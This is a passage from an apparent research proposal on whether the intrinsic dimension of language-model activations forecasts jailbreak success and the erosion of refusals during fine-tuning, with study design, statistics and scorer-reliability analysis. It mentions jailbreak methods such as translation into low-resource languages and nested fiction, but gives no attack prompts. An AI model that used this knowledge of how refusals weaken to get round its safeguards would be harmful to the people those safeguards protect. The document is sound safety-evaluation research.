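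A better starting point is the 75 base models that Chang and colleagues used, three trained on each of 25 pretraining datasets. They have released their 150 safety-trained versions, so researchers could already compare dimension with failure rates across finished models. To follow dimension through training, researchers would have to repeat the safety training and save more checkpoints. Training and scoring one model took Chang's group about 32 hours on an H200, a data-centre chip. All 75 would take about 2,400 hours on one chip, or about twelve days on eight.

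### The forecast

After safety training, the group would fine-tune each model separately on Alpaca and on school mathematics problems. In Cao and colleagues' tests, Alpaca weakened refusals and mathematics mostly didn't, so the study would include both outcomes. Refusals can weaken within 25 steps, so the group might save checkpoints after 5, 10, 25, 50, 100 and 200 steps.

The test would run the same prompts at every checkpoint and estimate dimension at the same layers, calibrating the estimator each time. Estimating dimension separately for harmful requests, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and ordinary text would show whether a change is specific to harmful requests. The system prompt must stay the same word for word, because paraphrasing can change the results. When Park and colleagues paraphrased each of their personality prompts ten times, attack success varied between paraphrases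 of the same prompt with a standard deviation of 4.5 to 7.9 percentage points.

The group would choose the layer, cloud and estimator using models from five of the datasets and half of the attack types. It would then test these choices, unchanged, on models from the other 20 datasets and the remaining attacks. The test needs many attack types because the most effective attack differs between models. Chang and colleagues compared 91 jailbreak templates on pairs of models from separate pretraining runs on the same data, and found that the same template was most effective on both models in only 27% of pairs.

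The forecast for the next checkpoint could take the form

$$A_{t+1} = a + b\,A_t + c\,X_t + e\,D_t$$

where $A_t$ is the current attack success rate, $X_t$ stands for the other baselines, $D_t$ is the dimension, and $a$, $b$, $c$ and $e$ are fitted numbers. The group would fit the equation with and without $D_t$ on all but one of the test datasets, predict the results for the models from the remaining one, and repeat this for each dataset. Dimension is useful if including it makes the predictions more accurate.

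### What dimension has to beat

| Baseline | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Current attack success rate | The rate often changes gradually, so the current value is already a good forecast |
| Projection onto the refusal direction | It predicted individual jailbreaks well in Park and colleagues' tests |
| Effective rank | The spread of variance may explain changes in local estimates |
| Activation norm (the length of the vectors) | Uneven growth in the activations changes the ratios between neighbour distances |
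| Surprisal | Local dimension tends to rise with it |
| Prompt length | It affects the bias of the estimates, though only when prompts differ |

For the refusal direction, the group should record both where the activations lie and how well the direction separates harmful from harmless requests. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations of safe models and applied it unchanged after fine-tuning had damaged their refusals. It still tended to score harmful requests higher, with an AUC of 0.75 or more in all 72 tests. But in 49 of them, its original cut-off classified no more than 60% of the requests correctly, because the activations had shifted. Base models without any safety training separated the requests almost as well as the safety-trained ones, so good separation is weak evidence that a model will refuse.

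An invented example with eight models shows why the baselines matter:

| Surprisal | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension | 9 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| Attack success | 10% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 30% | 40% |

Dimension and attack success have a correlation of 0.74 across all eight models (p = 0.03), but dimension does not help predict attack success once surprisal is known. Among the four models with a surprisal of 2, those with dimension 9 have the same success rates as those with dimension 11. The same is true of dimensions 12 and 14 among the other four.

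The partial correlation measures what remains after holding surprisal fixed. Writing $D$, $A$ and $S$ for dimension, attack success and surprisal, it is

$$\frac{r_{DA} - r_{DS}\,r_{AS}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{DS}^2)(1-r_{AS}^2)}}$$

Here $r_{DS}$ is 0.83 and $r_{AS}$ is 0.89. Their product is 0.74, the same as $r_{DA}$, so the partial correlation is zero. Dimension might still affect refusals by changing surprisal. But a developer could use surprisal alone to forecast failure, which would take less computation.

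### How many models

The University of Sussex's *Table of critical values for Pearson's r* shows that a correlation must exceed 0.878 to reach p < 0.05 with five models, or 0.361 with 30. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of five models would reach significance only about one time in eight, and its estimate would then be much too high.

The number of independent models needed to detect a true correlation $r$ is approximately

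$$N = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}}\right)^2 + 3$$

where 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5%, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the correlation. For a correlation of 0.5, this gives 29, the same as in a worked example from UC Davis Health. For 0.3, it gives 85. Each baseline held fixed adds one more model.

Measurement error further raises the number of models needed. Suppose repeat measurements correlate with the first ones at 0.75, both for dimension and for attack success. A true correlation of 0.5 between the two would then appear as 0.375, and detecting it would take about 54 models.

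Checkpoints from a single run don't count as independent samples. If dimension falls steadily through 20 checkpoints while attack success rises steadily, the correlation will be close to −1 even if the two are unrelated. Models trained on the same data aren't fully independent either. In Chang and colleagues' results, the pretraining dataset accounts for 49% of the variance in average failure rates, the particular pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the safety-training examples for 19%.

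With these figures, the average of three models from one dataset has a variance of $0.49 + 0.51/3$, or 0.66 times that of a single model, so the three give roughly as much information as 1.5 independent models. The 60 models from the 20 test datasets therefore give about as much as 30 independent models. Training each base model a second time with the examples in a different order would raise this only to about 32. The 60 models give more information if dimension varies a lot between models trained on the same data.

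Thirty models are barely enough to detect a correlation of 0.5. After controlling for surprisal, effective rank, activation norm and the refusal projection, the smallest partial correlation the study could reliably detect would be about 0.53, so it would probably miss a weak predictor.

The error bars also have to account for the grouping, and researchers can do this by resampling whole datasets instead of single models. Doing so can change a conclusion. In Adly's study of symmetry in neural networks, the confidence interval for the main result was 0.92 to 2.05 with simple resampling. When Adly resampled both the training runs and the groups they belonged to, the interval widened to −0.63 to 1.72, which includes zero.

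### Scoring the attacks

Attack success may be harder to measure than dimension. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, and scored it in three ways:

| Scorer | What counts as success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | The answer contains no listed refusal phrase | 96.0% |
| Trained classifier | The classifier gives the answer a risk score above 0.5 | 62.7% |
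| Qwen3 with written criteria | The answer isn't a refusal, and is specific and convincing | 2.7% |

Part of the disagreement came from answers that neither refused nor helped. One model's answer was just the request translated back into English in 31 of 50 cases. The classifier wasn't always more lenient than Qwen3. For an attack that hides the request in layers of fiction, it found no successes, while Qwen3 found a success rate of 37.3%.

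The choice of scorer can also change which of two models has the higher success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* cites a test in which a rule-based scorer gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT scorer gave 64% and 36%.

If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the reported rate is

$$\text{TPR}\times\alpha + \text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)$$

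where TPR is the share of real successes that the scorer catches, and FPR is the share of other answers that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose two models both comply with 20% of requests, and the scorer catches 90% of real successes in each. If the FPR is 5% for the first model and 25% for the second, the reported rates are 22% and 38%. If the second model also has the higher dimension, a relation appears where none exists.

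Scorer error can hide a relation just as easily. If the first model complied with 20% of requests and the scorer's false positive rate on it was 25%, while the second model complied with 40% and the scorer's false positive rate on it was 3%, both models would have a reported compliance rate of about 38%.

Error rates do vary this much between models. In Chang and colleagues' audit of 15 models, the scorer's precision (the share of reported successes that people agreed were successes) ranged from 0.53 to 0.91. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit with 6,642 human labels, found that accuracy also depends on the combination of model and attack. It found that scorers do little better than chance overall, which is too pessimistic for ordinary use because people labelled only answers that another scorer had already flagged as harmful. But many attack searches select answers in the same way.

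A common correction multiplies the reported success rate by the scorer's precision, but this works only if the scorer misses few real successes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four scorers with human labels on 596 answers. One classifier had a precision of 0.84 and caught 97% of the harmful answers, so the correction would work well. A general chat model had a higher precision of 0.94 but caught only 17%, so multiplying its rate by 0.94 would give about a sixth of the true rate.

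A safer method is to have people label a random sample of each model's answers, including answers the scorer didn't flag. The labelers shouldn't know which model wrote an answer or what that model's dimension is. The group can then estimate TPR and FPR for each model and solve the equation for $\alpha$. Labeling a hundred answers from each of the 60 test models would take 6,000 labels, which may be the most expensive part of the study. A second automatic scorer is a useful check but can't replace the labels, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests where nearly all the scorers agreed and were usually wrong.

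Incoherent answers need their own category, since later fine-tuning may produce more of them. The number of attempts per request must also be the same for every model. If a scorer wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes and the attacker gets 50 attempts per request, about 39.5% of requests will appear to succeed even if every attempt fails.

### Results for and against each claim

Before looking at the test models, the group would publish the direction it expects and the results that would change its mind:

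| Claim | Confirmed if | Weakened if | Refuted if |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt's dimension shows whether it is an attack | Dimension separates attacks from harmless prompts of similar length, style and surprisal, and improves on the baselines | It separates them, but the baselines do as well without it | The AUC is reliably between 0.45 and 0.55 |
| A model's dimension predicts how easily people can jailbreak it | The correlation has the expected sign and remains after holding the baselines fixed | The correlation disappears once the baselines are fixed | The confidence interval excludes correlations of 0.5 or more in the expected direction |
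| A change in dimension warns that refusals are about to fail | Dimension changes before refusals weaken and reduces forecast errors by at least 10% | It changes only as refusals weaken, or improves on the current success rate but not on the other baselines | It changes equally in runs that lose their refusals and runs that keep them |

The thresholds are a matter of judgement, but choosing them in advance prevents the group from adjusting them to fit the results. A wide confidence interval would leave a claim undecided. For the first claim, the group should also test whether local dimension separates successful attacks from attacks the same model refuses.

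Published predictions make disappointing results harder to overlook. Chang and colleagues predicted that their scorer would agree with people at a level of at least 0.8, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but reported 0.52. Adly changed the main measure after seeing the data and therefore calls the result exploratory.

### Changing dimension directly

To test whether dimension causes failures, the group could train three copies of each base model on the same safety data. One copy would have a term in its training loss that lowers the local dimension of its activations, and another would have a term that raises it. Both terms would work by changing the ratios between neighbour distances. The third copy would be a control, with a term of similar strength that lengthens all the activations by the same factor and so leaves the ratios unchanged.

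The control matters because any extra constraint might affect refusals. Adly's experiment used a similar control. Some networks averaged their outputs over copies of each input rotated by angles that matched the task's symmetry, while others used the same number of copies at the wrong angles. The networks with the wrong angles did worse than those with no constraint, so averaging alone couldn't explain the benefit of the right angles.

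The group would also have to check what the extra terms did. Training could satisfy them merely by clustering the model's activations, and a comparison with simulated clouds would help detect this. If the refusal projection or surprisal also changed, the experiment wouldn't isolate the effect of dimension.

This experiment needs fewer models than the forecast, because it compares copies of the same base model. Chang and colleagues' figures imply that a model's failure rate varies with the order of the safety-training examples, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, so two copies typically differ by about 3. About ten base models would give an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 3 points, as long as the extra terms don't make the results more variable.

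If attack success rose in the low-dimensional copies and fell in the high-dimensional ones, that would support the hypothesis that failure comes from too few dimensions. The opposite pattern would support the hypothesis that it comes from too many. If neither kind of copy differed from the control, dimension could still predict failure without causing it.
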